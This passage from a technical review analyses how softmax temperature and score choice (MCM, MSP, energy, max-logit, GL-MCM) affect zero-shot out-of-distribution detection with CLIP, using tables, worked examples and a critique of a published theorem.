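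Liang and colleagues instead propose LogitGap, the average gap between the largest logit and the others. Over all K classes, it equals the sharpness multiplied by K/(K − 1), so it also discards level and gives their two images almost the same score (1.540 and 1.543). They argue that its advantage over MCM grows as τ rises, because a flatter softmax loses more information. For the version that uses all K classes, the approximation for S_τ implies that the advantage shrinks, because the LogitGap and MCM rankings become identical as τ grows. The version they recommend uses only the highest-ranked classes, which changes the ranking.

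Liang and colleagues also report average logits from CLIP B/16 with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which illustrate level and sharpness for real images. The figures below are those logits divided by 100 to recover cosines.

| Images | Largest cosine | Average of the other 999 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 0.308 | 0.173 | 0.135 |
| iNaturalist | 0.265 | 0.179 | 0.086 |
| SUN | 0.267 | 0.179 | 0.088 |
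| Textures | 0.287 | 0.189 | 0.098 |

The OOD images match the ImageNet classes slightly better on average than the ImageNet images do. A score that follows the average cosine therefore tends to rank OOD images as more in-distribution than ImageNet images. With ImageNet-1k as the ID set, De la Jara and colleagues found that energy at τ = 1 had an AUROC of 42.7%, worse than guessing, and an FPR95 of 97%.

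### Low temperatures emphasise the closest competitor

In the rewritten softmax formula, S_τ = 1 / [1 + Σ exp((s_j − s_top)/τ)], every term in the sum shrinks as τ falls towards zero, but the term for the runner-up class shrinks most slowly and eventually dominates the sum. If g is the gap between the best class and the runner-up, S_τ approaches 1 − exp(−g/τ), and the ranking depends on g alone. The energy score approaches the max-logit score, because the other classes add at most τ · log K to s_top, and this goes to zero.

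CLIP's native scale of τ = 0.01 is low, but not low enough to come close to this limit when there are many classes. A class that trails the best one by 0.01 contributes exp(−1), or about 0.37, to the sum. A class that trails by 0.05 contributes only about 0.007, but a hundred of them contribute 0.67 together. On ImageNet, many classes with mediocre scores can therefore affect MSP more than the second-best class does.

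The gap between the two largest cosines is a poor score on ImageNet. Ming and colleagues tried exp(s_top − s_second), where s_top is the largest cosine and s_second the second-largest. It averaged 89.19% FPR95 on the older ImageNet suite, more than twice MCM's 42.74%. MSP is much closer to MCM. De la Jara and colleagues found it only about seven points worse on the OpenOOD v1.5 sets.

Energy at native scale is likewise close to the max-logit score only when there are few classes. The other classes can add at most 0.023 to the largest cosine when there are 10 classes in total, 0.046 when there are 100 and 0.069 when there are 1,000. In the averages above, the largest cosine of an ImageNet image exceeds that of an OOD image by only 0.02 to 0.04, so adding several hundredths can change the ranking of many images.

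The baseline results of Liang and colleagues are consistent with this. The "harder sets" use OOD images from NINCO and two other collections built to contain no ImageNet classes, and the "far-OOD sets" use images from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

| ID set | OOD images | Max-logit FPR95 | Energy FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 8.40 | 8.70 |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 20.20 | 20.80 |
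| ImageNet-100 | harder sets | 46.68 | 52.46 |
| ImageNet-1k | harder sets | 77.47 | 81.61 |
| ImageNet-1k | far-OOD sets | 64.86 | 77.39 |

With 10 or 20 classes, the two scores are less than a point apart. With 100 or more, energy is worse by 4 to 13 points. On the harder sets, the gap is larger for ImageNet-100 than for ImageNet-1k, so the choice of images must matter as well as the number of classes.

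### An example with five classes

Suppose a task has five classes. Image A shows one of them. Image B shows none of them but has something in common with all five. Image C shows one of them, but a second class name fits it almost as well, as might happen with two similar breeds of dog. The cosines in this example are invented.

| | A (ID) | B (OOD) | C (ID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosines | 0.27, 0.20, 0.19, 0.19, 0.18 | 0.28, 0.26, 0.255, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.255, 0.21, 0.20, 0.20 |
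| average cosine | 0.206 | 0.259 | 0.225 |
| sharpness | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| gap to the runner-up | 0.070 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| max-logit score | 0.270 | 0.280 | 0.260 |
| softmax at τ = 1 (MCM) | 0.2131 | 0.2042 | 0.2070 |
| softmax at τ = 0.01 (MSP) | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.618 |
| energy at τ = 1 | 1.8160 | 1.8685 | 1.8348 |
| energy at τ = 0.01 | 0.2700 | 0.2828 | 0.2648 |

We can check the formulas on image B at τ = 1. The identity gives log S = 0.28 − 1.8685 = −1.5885, so S = 0.2042, as in the table. The approximations give log 5 + 0.259 + 0.00006 = 1.8685 for energy and 1/5 + 0.021/5 = 0.2042 for MCM.

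The max-logit score ranks B, the OOD image, first because B has the largest single cosine. Energy also ranks B first at both temperatures. MCM ranks B last because B's largest cosine is only slightly higher than its other four.

The softmax temperature can matter for detection because it can change which of two images scores higher. It doesn't change the order of A and B. Both scores put A ahead, MCM by less than 0.01 and MSP by 0.24. But the two scores order image C and the OOD image, B, differently. MCM puts C above B because C's best match is further above its average. MSP puts C below B because C's runner-up is only 0.005 behind its best match and takes a large share of the probability. As τ is lowered from 1, the order of B and C reverses at about τ = 0.016, close to the native scale.

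Temperature also changes the energy ranking. At τ = 1, the energy score ranks C above A because C has the higher average cosine. At native scale, it ranks A above C, as the max-logit score does.

Of the five scores, only MCM ranks both ID images above the OOD image, but the numbers in this example favor MCM. Another OOD image could have the cosines 0.17, 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.08. It matches every class poorly, and its max-logit and energy scores are both far below those of the other three images. Each of its cosines is 0.10 lower than A's corresponding cosine, so MCM and MSP both give it the same score as A and would accept it whenever they accept A.

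### How much the temperature matters in practice

The high-temperature approximation predicts that once τ is large compared with the spread of the cosines, raising it further should change little. Ming and colleagues observed this. They report similar performance for MCM at any τ from 0.5 to 100, and with ImageNet-100 as ID and the iNaturalist plants as OOD, τ = 10 did about as well as τ = 1. (They also prove that under certain conditions any τ above some bound gives an FPR no higher than the max-logit score does.)

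The threshold has to change with τ, though. For ImageNet-100, for example, it would fall from about 0.011 to about 0.0101 at τ = 10. A very high τ can also make different scores round to the same number in half-precision arithmetic, which many people use to run CLIP faster. With 1,000 classes and τ = 100, a difference of 0.01 in sharpness changes the score by only 0.0000001, which is too small for half precision to represent near 0.001. At τ = 1 the change is a hundred times larger, and half precision can represent it.

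Lowering τ to the native scale has a much larger effect. De la Jara and colleagues ran MSP and MCM on the same model and images across seventeen ID sets, so any difference comes from the temperature. The table gives FPR95 for eight of the sets, including Caltech-101 (101 kinds of object) and Clipart (drawings).

| ID set | MSP (τ = 0.01) | MCM (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 68 | 61 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 77 | 23 |
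| Oxford Pets | 34 | 8 |
| Food-101 | 23 | 10 |
| Caltech-101 | 34 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 83 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 98 |
| Clipart | 82 | 85 |

Averaged over sixteen of the sets, excluding one that overlapped with its own OOD images, MSP had an FPR95 of 63.7% and MCM had 55.8%. MCM was better on eleven sets, MSP was better on two by at most three points, and they tied on three. A later run on all the available images gave similar figures for ImageNet-1k, 66.4% for MSP and 60.7% for MCM.

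The gaps are largest on birds and pets, where many class names are similar. These cases are probably like image C in the five-class example. A photograph of a sparrow may match several sparrow names almost equally well, which lowers MSP a lot but MCM only slightly. On EuroSAT the temperature makes no difference because both scores fail completely. Changing τ cannot help much when an image's cosines have no clear peak.

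Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, found a similar gap in models that were no longer zero-shot. They used CoOp, a method that keeps CLIP frozen and learns the wording around the class names, as numerical vectors, from a few labelled images per class. With Caltech-101 as ID, MCM had a much lower average FPR95 than MSP on all four image encoders in this comparison:

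| Image encoder | MSP | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.67 | 14.67 |
| ResNet-101 | 27.11 | 8.54 |
| ViT-B/32 | 26.40 | 6.17 |
| ViT-L/14 | 15.85 | 3.50 |

The softmax at native scale remained the weaker of the two detectors after CoOp training, even though CoOp trains with a softmax loss.

Ming and Li say that MCM's temperature needs to be tuned on each dataset, which seems to contradict the 2022 finding that any temperature from 0.5 to 100 works about equally well. The approximation supports the 2022 finding within that range. Tuning could still matter between CLIP's native 0.01 and 0.5, where the score shifts from being dominated by close competitors to measuring sharpness. But a zero-shot detector has no OOD images to tune on, and using τ = 1 avoids the need to tune.

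### Papers use the same names for different scores

Much of the confusion about these baselines comes from whether the code multiplies CLIP's raw cosines by 100, as CLIP does for classification, before applying the softmax. The softmax temperature may be set to 1 either way, in which case the raw cosines give MCM and the multiplied ones give MSP.

The energy score has the same ambiguity. Taking log [exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)] gives the energy at τ = 1, which follows the average cosine. Multiplying each cosine by 100 first gives 100 times the energy at τ = 0.01, which is much closer to the max-logit score. Either could be reported as "energy with temperature 1". Only the max-logit score is unaffected, because its ranking does not depend on the scale.

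The papers cited here do in fact use the names differently:

| Paper | MCM | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues | cosines at τ = 1 | linear layer trained on ImageNet labels | the same trained layer |
| Ming and Li | cosines, with τ to be tuned | cosines at native scale | linear layer trained on a few labelled images |
| Liang and colleagues | cosines at high τ, judging by the results | treated as the same score as MCM | cosines at or near native scale, judging by the results |
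| De la Jara and colleagues | cosines at high τ | cosines at native scale | cosines at τ = 1 |

"MSP" thus has at least three meanings. In the 2022 paper it comes from a classifier trained on labelled images, so its average FPR95 of 59.89% on ImageNet-1k is not a zero-shot result. Ming and Li report both a trained version and one computed from cosines. They write the native scale as a multiplier of 100 instead of a temperature of 0.01. Liang and colleagues say that MCM and MSP compute equivalent scores and analyse only one of them. The formulas are equivalent, but the results differ by 54 points on CUB-200. De la Jara and colleagues list the two separately with different results, although one of their figure captions equates them.

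The temperatures Liang and colleagues used can be inferred from their results. Their MCM has an FPR95 of 31.49% on iNaturalist and 58.76% on Textures, each within a point of the 2022 figures at τ = 1, but any τ from about 0.5 upwards would match those figures as closely. Their energy score cannot have used τ = 1 on raw cosines, because it would then have depended almost entirely on the average cosine. The iNaturalist plants have a higher average cosine than the ImageNet images, so the AUROC there should have been below 50%, but it is 87.08%. CLIP's native logit scale fits this result much better, and it also fits the small gap between energy and max-logit when there are only 10 or 20 classes.

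De la Jara and colleagues clearly report the energy score at τ = 1. They label it that way in their main table, and its AUROC of 42.7% on ImageNet-1k is what one would expect from the average cosine. In their appendix they call the score "native-scale", which must be a slip or refer to something else.

So when one paper reports an FPR95 of 77% for energy with CLIP on ImageNet and another reports 97%, they are testing different scores on partly different images. The τ = 1 version is not always worse. On EuroSAT, De la Jara and colleagues found that it had an FPR95 of 22%, compared with 61% for the max-logit score. Rerunning that experiment with the cosines multiplied by 100 would probably give a figure much closer to 61%, which might look like a failure to replicate the original result.

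## Why does softmax scaling help on ImageNet when raw cosine similarity does not?

Ming and colleagues measured what the softmax contributes by removing it. They scored each image by its largest cosine similarity alone (the max-logit score) and compared the results with MCM at τ = 1. They tested both scores with CLIP-B/16 on the four OOD sets of the older ImageNet suite. The figures are percentages averaged over those sets.

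| ID set | Classes | FPR95 without softmax | FPR95 with softmax | AUROC without softmax | AUROC with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 69.08 | 42.74 | 83.59 | 90.77 |
| ImageNet-20 | 20 | 13.93 | 2.60 | 97.71 | 99.32 |
| ImageNet-10 | 10 | 2.22 | 0.33 | 99.46 | 99.78 |
| Food-101 | 101 | 2.37 | 1.86 | 99.28 | 99.43 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 99.98 | 99.89 |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 0.14 | 1.70 | 99.95 | 99.62 |

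On ImageNet-1k, the softmax lowers FPR95 by 26 points, with gains on every OOD set ranging from 19 points on Places to 31 on the iNaturalist plants. On Stanford Cars it makes no difference. On Oxford Pets it makes errors twelve times as frequent, though they remain rare. On Food-101 it lowers FPR95 on Textures from 8.33% to 4.04% but raises it slightly on the other three sets.

MCM also has a lower FPR95 than max-logit in other tests. On the OpenOOD v1.5 sets, De la Jara and colleagues measured 60.7% for MCM and 75.7% for max-logit. *△Energy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a random 40% of ImageNet's classes as ID and the other 60% as OOD, so both groups of images came from the same collection. MCM had an FPR95 of 53.34% and max-logit 69.12%. The benefit of softmax scaling therefore doesn't depend on OOD images looking different from ImageNet photographs.

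*Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger gain. Its method adds neutral prompts, such as "a large photo of the scene we live in", to the list of ID names. These prompts count in the softmax's denominator but can't be the best match. On ImageNet-1k, average FPR95 was 63.75% without the softmax and 32.79% with it. But as Lee and colleagues point out, removing the softmax also removes the neutral prompts, because they affect only the denominator. This leaves the max-logit score, computed from bare class names. The 31-point difference therefore combines the effects of the softmax and the neutral prompts, and the 26-point difference in the table above is a cleaner estimate for the softmax alone.

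### Nearly equal cosines

Ming and colleagues explain the gain from softmax scaling by observing that an OOD image has nearly equal cosine similarities to all the ID classes, whereas an ID image matches one class much better than the average. They trace this to contrastive training, which tends to spread embeddings evenly over a sphere when the loss uses a low temperature. In 512 dimensions, evenly spread points are all about the same distance from one another. The largest cosines of ID and OOD images overlap heavily, but they say the softmax magnifies the difference between the two groups.

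At τ = 1, the softmax squeezes the cosines into a much narrower range of scores, so "magnifies" can't be meant literally. Stretching or compressing a score wouldn't change FPR95 or AUROC anyway, because they depend only on the order of the images. Replacing s_top with exp(s_top), for example, would leave the whole table unchanged. The softmax changes the order only because it divides by a sum that differs from image to image.

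Near-equality is also a poor detection score in its own right. Ming and colleagues tried two direct measures of it on ImageNet-1k, the variance of the cosines and the negative entropy of the softmax probabilities. Their average FPR95 was 78.11% and 92.37%, both worse than max-logit's 69.08%. (At τ = 1 the entropy is approximately log K − V/2, where V is the variance, so the two should rank images almost identically. The gap between them suggests a different temperature or rounding errors.)

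Variance probably fails because one good match hardly affects it when there are 1,000 classes. An ImageNet image's best match typically has a cosine similarity 0.135 above the average, which adds only about 0.00002 to the variance. A standard deviation of 0.03 among the other classes adds about 0.0009. The useful part of the explanation is therefore how far the best match is above the average, rather than how similar the other classes' scores are to each other.

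### Theorem 3.1 and its proof

Ming and colleagues also give a formal argument, their Theorem 3.1. Let s_second be the second-largest cosine, λ the threshold for MCM, and λ_raw the threshold for s_top when there is no softmax. They assume that some δ > 0 exists such that every OOD image satisfies

average of (s_second − s_i) over the K − 1 classes other than the best match < δ.

As stated, the assumption is always true, because cosines lie between −1 and 1 and any δ above 2 satisfies it. It is informative only if δ is small, which means the runner-up's similarity is barely above the average for the classes below the best match. It does not limit the similarity of the best match itself.

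The theorem then gives a bound

T = λ(K − 1)(λ_raw + δ − s_second) / (Kλ − 1)

such that for any temperature τ > T, MCM's false positive rate is no higher than max-logit's. The proof shows that any OOD image MCM accepts must also pass the max-logit threshold.

1. MCM accepts an image if its score exceeds λ. Taking reciprocals, this means that the sum of exp((s_i − s_top)/τ) over all K classes is less than 1/λ.
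2. For any number x, e^x ≥ 1 + x. The sum is therefore at least K minus the total of (s_top − s_i)/τ. So for an accepted image, the total of (s_top − s_i) over all classes must exceed (K − 1/λ)τ.
3. The best class contributes zero to this total. For each of the others, split the difference at the runner-up: s_top − s_i = (s_top − s_second) + (s_second − s_i). Summed over the K − 1 classes, the first bracket gives (K − 1)(s_top − s_second), and by the assumption the second gives less than (K − 1)δ.
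4. Dividing by K − 1 and rearranging gives s_top > s_second − δ + (K − 1/λ)τ/(K − 1).
5. If the right-hand side is at least λ_raw, then s_top exceeds λ_raw, and the max-logit detector accepts the image too. Solving this condition for τ gives the bound T.

The condition is therefore stricter than necessary. MCM could accept a few OOD images that max-logit rejects and still have the lower false positive rate, as long as it rejected a larger number that max-logit accepts. The theorem also gives no estimate of the size of the improvement.

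### Checking the bound

Ming and colleagues checked the condition with ImageNet-100 as ID and the iNaturalist plants as OOD, where the softmax lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points. From their plots they estimated λ_raw ≈ 0.26, δ ≈ 0.03, s_second ≈ 0.23 and λ ≈ 0.011. With K = 100,

T ≈ 0.011 × 99 × (0.26 + 0.03 − 0.23) / (1.1 − 1) ≈ 0.65.

Since τ = 1 is above 0.65, they conclude that the softmax is provably better in this case.

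The result is very sensitive to rounding because the denominator, Kλ − 1, is the difference between two similar numbers. A threshold of 0.0105, which also rounds to 0.011, would halve the denominator and give T ≈ 1.25, so the condition would fail at τ = 1. A threshold of 0.0114 would give T ≈ 0.48. The published estimate isn't precise enough to settle whether the condition holds.

Ming and colleagues call T a constant, but it contains s_second, which varies from image to image. For the guarantee to cover every OOD image, T has to use the lowest s_second among them. If the other estimates are right, T exceeds 1 when any OOD image has a runner-up cosine below about 0.198. The value 0.23 looks like a typical one.

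The same goes for δ, which has to hold for all OOD images, and 0.03 may be too low even for a typical plant. The 100 classes are a random sample of the 1,000, and by Liang and colleagues' averages, the plants' mean cosine to the ImageNet names is about 0.18, 0.05 below a runner-up of 0.23. T rises to 0.87 with δ = 0.05 and passes 1 when δ is above about 0.062. The check makes the theorem's condition plausible for many of the plants, but doesn't prove it for all of them.

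### The threshold moves with the temperature

A more basic difficulty with the bound is that λ depends on τ. If we fixed λ at 0.011 and kept raising the temperature, every MCM score would fall towards 1/K = 0.01, and the detector would eventually reject every image, including the ID ones. Its false positive rate would then be zero, and the theorem would hold trivially. In practice, we reset λ at each temperature so that the detector still accepts 95% of ID images.

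Ming and colleagues do not work out what happens to T in that case, but the high-temperature approximation makes it easy to do. Let g be the sharpness of the ID image that sits exactly at the 95% threshold. Then λ ≈ (1 + g/τ)/K, and Kλ − 1 ≈ g/τ. Substituting both into the condition τ > T and rearranging gives

gτ/(τ + g) > [(K − 1)/K] × (λ_raw + δ − s_second).

When τ is much larger than g, the left-hand side is close to g. With many classes, (K − 1)/K is close to 1, so the condition becomes

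g > λ_raw + δ − s_second.

The condition no longer depends on the temperature. It requires only that ID images score far enough above their own average. With the published estimates, g is about 0.1 and the right-hand side is 0.06, so the condition holds. If λ were actually 0.0105, g would be about 0.05 and the condition would fail at every high temperature.

The bound T itself rises almost in proportion to τ:

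| τ | λ that accepts 95% of ID images | T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.0101 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0.01001 | 59 |

Raising the temperature therefore can't make the condition hold on a task where it fails by a clear margin at τ = 1. Oxford Pets appears to be such a task. MCM's FPR95 on Pets is 1.70% at τ = 1, compared with 0.14% for max-logit, and raising τ further hardly changes how MCM ranks the images. The theorem is still true for Pets, but its condition is very unlikely to hold at any temperature when λ is set at 95%.

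We can also compare the two detectors without using δ or the runner-up. At high temperature, MCM accepts an image if s_top is at least s_mean + g, while the max-logit detector accepts it if s_top is at least λ_raw. MCM is therefore stricter whenever s_mean is above λ_raw − g, which is roughly 0.16 with the estimates for ImageNet-100. Most of the plants are probably above this threshold, since their average s_mean is about 0.18.

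### Subtracting a shared offset

The comparison of thresholds suggests a simpler explanation for why the softmax helps. An image's cosine similarities may all be somewhat high or low for reasons that have little to do with its class. MCM's softmax in effect subtracts this shared offset, which remains in the max-logit score.

Suppose the classes are again dog, cat and truck, and the tree photograph has cosines of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.15. A clear photograph of a dog has 0.27, 0.24 and 0.18. A second photograph of a dog, perhaps dark and cluttered, has cosines that are each 0.09 lower: 0.18, 0.15 and 0.09. The max-logit score ranks the tree (0.19) above the second dog (0.18). MCM gives both dogs 0.347 and the tree 0.339, so it ranks both dogs above the tree.

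Such an offset could come from what the concept vectors have in common. If we scale all embeddings to length 1, a cosine is a dot product, so the average of an image's K cosines is its dot product with the average of the K concept vectors. The prompts all contain "a photo of a", and ImageNet's class names are so varied that this average vector probably represents little more than "a photo of something". How well an image fits that description may vary with its style and quality, but it is a poor indicator of whether the image shows one of the 1,000 classes.

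Lee and colleagues found some evidence that CLIP's cosines reflect more than content. When they compared CIFAR-10 images with meaningless placeholders such as "xx xx", longer placeholders had higher average cosines. Images with no matching class name also tended to be closer to a long sentence that mentioned no concrete object than to the class names, while a picture of a cat was still closest to "cat". These effects may be why their neutral prompts help. At high temperature, their score is approximately the best ID cosine minus the average cosine over all the ID names and neutral prompts.

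The best evidence that softmax helps mainly by subtracting the average similarity is De la Jara and colleagues' finding that sharpness, s_top − s_mean, matches MCM's FPR95 to within 0.2 points. Sharpness uses no exponentials, and their core benchmarks include ImageNet-1k, so almost all of the softmax's advantage there must come from the subtraction.

Subtraction could help in two ways. It could move the ID and OOD groups further apart on average, or it could reduce the variation within each group. Liang and colleagues' average cosines for ImageNet-1k indicate how much it does of the former:

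| OOD set | ID lead in largest cosine | ID lead after subtracting the average of the other classes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.006 |
| SUN | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Textures | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.016 |

The ID lead grows most on Textures, but the softmax lowers FPR95 by 31 points on iNaturalist and 29 on Textures, so the wider gap between the averages can't be the whole explanation. Most of the gain on iNaturalist probably comes from reduced variation within the groups. Subtracting each image's average cosine from its largest reduces this variation if, within a group, images whose average cosine is 0.01 higher tend to have a largest cosine more than 0.005 higher.

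Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, report a similar benefit from a different subtraction. They find that the largest ID cosine is higher on average for ID images than for OOD images, but that the two groups separate better after subtracting the similarity to a prompt for unknown content, such as "an unrelated object". Their formal statement is weaker because it compares only the average of this difference for ID and OOD images. A higher average for ID images doesn't guarantee better separation, since the variation within each group can also change.

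Subtracting the average hurts detection when the average itself helps to identify ID images. On Oxford Pets, every class name is a breed of cat or dog, so the average concept vector probably represents something like "a photo of a cat or dog". A pet photo matches that description much better than a plant photo does. MCM removes this information, which the max-logit score keeps.

### How the number and variety of classes matter

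In Ming and colleagues' results, the softmax helps more as the number of ImageNet classes grows. The figures below are FPR95 on the iNaturalist plants alone. (The ImageNet-100 value without the softmax follows from the 22.6-point improvement they report.)

| ID set | Without softmax | With softmax | Improvement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 2.40 | 0.12 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet-20 | 14.96 | 1.02 | 13.9 |
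| ImageNet-100 | 40.7 | 18.13 | 22.6 |
| ImageNet-1k | 61.66 | 30.91 | 30.8 |

These ID sets differ in both the number of classes and which classes they contain, so the trend could partly reflect the choice of classes. De la Jara and colleagues tested the effect of class count more directly by drawing eight random subsets of ImageNet classes at each size and keeping the OOD images fixed. Max-logit fell further behind MCM as the subsets grew.

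This is probably because each added class name gives an OOD image another chance of a good accidental match. As a rough calculation, if an image's cosines varied around their average like independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average with 10 classes, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. Fitted to the averages for the plants, this calculation gives largest cosines of about 0.22, 0.245 and 0.265 respectively. An ID image's best match is usually its own class name, so its largest cosine would stay near 0.31 however many classes there were.

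The largest cosine would then be only about 0.04 higher for ID images than for OOD images, down from about 0.09. This hurts both scores, because both depend on the largest cosine. But it hurts the max-logit score more, because only that score still contains the shared offsets, and offsets of a few hundredths matter much more when the difference is only 0.04. A larger set of varied names also makes the average a steadier estimate of the offset.

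The number of classes can't be the whole cause, though. ImageNet-20 gains 11 points from the softmax with only 20 classes, while Stanford Cars gains nothing with 196 and Oxford Pets loses slightly with 37. De la Jara and colleagues' results include an even closer comparison, between two ID sets with 200 classes each and the same four sources of OOD images:

| ID set | Max-logit FPR95 | MCM FPR95 |
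|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | 44.8 | 34.8 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 3.0 | 26.1 |

The softmax improves detection by ten points on ImageNet-200 but worsens it by 23 on the bird dataset CUB-200, most likely because the ImageNet class names are more varied. The 200 bird species names share a subject, so their average cosine similarity with an image largely measures whether the image shows a bird. The softmax removes this average, which discards the best evidence that a picture of a plant or a building is out of distribution. The 200 ImageNet names have no common subject. Ming and colleagues included CUB-200 in their main MCM results but not in their ablation without the softmax, so the ablation understates how much the softmax can hurt.

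### Classifiers trained with cross-entropy

Researchers had often found that scores based on raw logits outperform softmax scores for ordinary classifiers. Ming and colleagues reproduced this result with CLIP's features. They froze the image encoder and trained a linear layer on ImageNet's labels with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct class. The table gives average FPR95 on the older ImageNet suite.

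| Image encoder | Energy, trained layer | MSP, trained layer | MCM, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 35.92 | 59.89 | 42.74 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 29.42 | 53.71 | 38.17 |

With the trained layer on CLIP-B features, the softmax score is 24 points worse than energy. In the zero-shot ablation on the same features, softmax was 26 points better than raw cosines. Ming and colleagues attribute this reversal to the training loss. Cross-entropy heavily penalises nearly equal logits, so after training the correct class already has a much higher logit than the rest. They argue that applying a softmax to such logits makes the classifier overconfident on OOD images as well.

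The explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes both the training and the temperature. A trained layer learns its own logit scale, so its MSP is closer to zero-shot MSP at native scale than to MCM at τ = 1. But temperature doesn't seem to explain the whole reversal, because MSP at native scale still beat max-logit in De la Jara and colleagues' zero-shot results on ImageNet-1k, with an FPR95 of 66.4% against 75.7%.

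The loss doesn't fully explain why raw logits work so well after training, either. Adding a constant to all of an image's logits leaves cross-entropy unchanged, so minimizing it doesn't directly train a classifier to give familiar images higher logits overall. Energy also doesn't always beat softmax after cross-entropy training. Shijo and colleagues found that the softmax score worked best for a ResNet-50d trained on ImageNet, and energy worst.

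The 35.92% figure is easy to misread because papers often print it beside zero-shot results. Lee and colleagues (2024) list it in the same table as MCM and their own method, correctly placed under a heading for methods that require training. A reader who misses the heading might conclude that energy beats MCM without training. Zero-shot energy did far worse than MCM in the ImageNet-1k results of both Liang and colleagues and De la Jara and colleagues.

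Zhu and colleagues' table for the older ImageNet suite probably combines results from different set-ups, so subtracting one row from another doesn't measure the effect of the softmax. Under "CLIP-based post-hoc methods", it lists an average FPR95 of 54.80% for energy, 52.49% for max-logit and 76.22% for MSP, and, further down, 42.74% for MCM. The MCM average is identical to the one Ming and colleagues measured, but the max-logit average is almost 17 points below their 69.08%. The same group includes ODIN, an older score that combines a softmax temperature with small changes to the input image. Its four FPR95 values are identical to those Lee and colleagues list for it among methods that require training.

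## What do image patches add to the global score?

The scores discussed so far use a single vector for the whole image. In *Zero-Shot In-Distribution Detection in Multi-Object Settings Using Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue that this works poorly when an ID object is only a small part of the picture. Their score, GL-MCM (global-local maximum concept matching), adds a second MCM score computed on the best-matching patch. They had in mind dataset builders who collect internet images of a rare class and want to keep a photograph that shows it in one corner, even if unlisted objects fill the rest.

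### How pooling dilutes a small object

CLIP's image encoder computes features for many positions in the image, 14 × 14 = 196 patches with ViT-B/16. The last attention layer then pools them into one vector. It gives each patch h a value vector v_h and a weight a_h, where the weights sum to one, and projects the weighted sum into the space that images share with text:

global embedding = Proj(a_1 v_1 + … + a_N v_N), where N is the number of patches.

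The weights depend on the image and not on the class names, so the layer cannot give extra weight to objects because the task lists them. If the patches showing a dog receive a tenth of the weight, the other nine tenths goes to patches showing the surroundings.

Suppose the classes are again dog, cat and truck, and a photograph shows a small dog beside a large tree. If the whole image has cosines of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16 with these classes, its MCM score is 0.340, almost the same as the 0.339 of the earlier tree photograph with no dog. A threshold of 0.343 rejects both photographs.

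### Moving patches into text space

The projection is linear, so it gives the same result before the sum as after it:

Proj(a_1 v_1 + … + a_N v_N) = a_1 Proj(v_1) + … + a_N Proj(v_N)

One can therefore compare each Proj(v_h) directly with text. In *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) used this to outline objects in images without any training. Their method, MaskCLIP, drops the attention weights and keeps each patch's projected value vector. The equation is exact for the pooling layer of CLIP's ResNets but not for the last layer of a vision transformer, which also adds its input to its output. Zhou and colleagues found that the method works there too. They advise against using the layer's ordinary output for each patch, because CLIP's pretraining trained only the query that produces the global vector.

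*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) describes this route as widely adopted, and De la Jara and colleagues used such value features for their own GL-MCM runs. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) compared patch features with the true outlines of objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and found that features that bypass the final pooling fit the outlines much better than CLIP's original patch outputs.

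Patch features are less reliable than the global embedding. *DeCLIP* (2025) explains that CLIP's training matched only the global embedding to captions, and *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) calls MaskCLIP's output noisy.

### The local score and the sum

Write s_i(h) for the cosine similarity between patch h and class i. The local score is the largest softmax probability over all patches and all classes:

S_local = max over h and i of exp(s_i(h)/τ) / [exp(s_1(h)/τ) + … + exp(s_K(h)/τ)]

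GL-MCM adds it to the global score with a weight w:

GL-MCM = MCM + w × S_local

Both parts use τ = 1. Miyai and colleagues set w to 0.5 for ImageNet and to 1 for their multi-object tests.

Suppose a patch on the dog's head in the example has cosines of 0.27, 0.23 and 0.16, which give a local score of 0.350, and the best patch of the photograph without a dog has cosines of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17, which give 0.339. With w = 1, the totals are 0.690 and 0.678. The two images differed by only 0.001 on MCM and now differ by 0.012.

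The high-temperature approximation applies to patches as well as to whole images. It gives

GL-MCM ≈ (1 + w)/K + [sharpness of the whole image + w × sharpness of the sharpest patch]/K

So GL-MCM ranks images by a weighted sum of two sharpness values. Like MCM, it ignores level.

### Tests with several objects per image

ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, so Miyai and colleagues built new ID sets from COCO and Pascal VOC, whose images have labels for every object of the listed types. They divided COCO's 80 object classes into 60 ID and 20 OOD classes and collected 5,000 images that each contain objects from exactly one ID class and at least one OOD class, such as a dog and a car. The VOC set has 1,000 such images, with 14 ID and 6 OOD classes.

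They mostly kept related COCO classes on the same side of the split. "Person" and "potted plant" had to be OOD because people and plants appear in many of the OOD test images. Those images came from iNaturalist, SUN, Textures, ImageNet-22K (a larger version of ImageNet) and a fifth set of multi-object pictures, selected from VOC when COCO was ID and from COCO when VOC was ID.

The table gives average FPR95 with ViT-B/16. The ImageNet-1k row uses the four OOD sets of the older suite.

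| ID set | MCM | Local score only | GL-MCM | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 42.74 | 73.59 | 35.25 | 0.5 |
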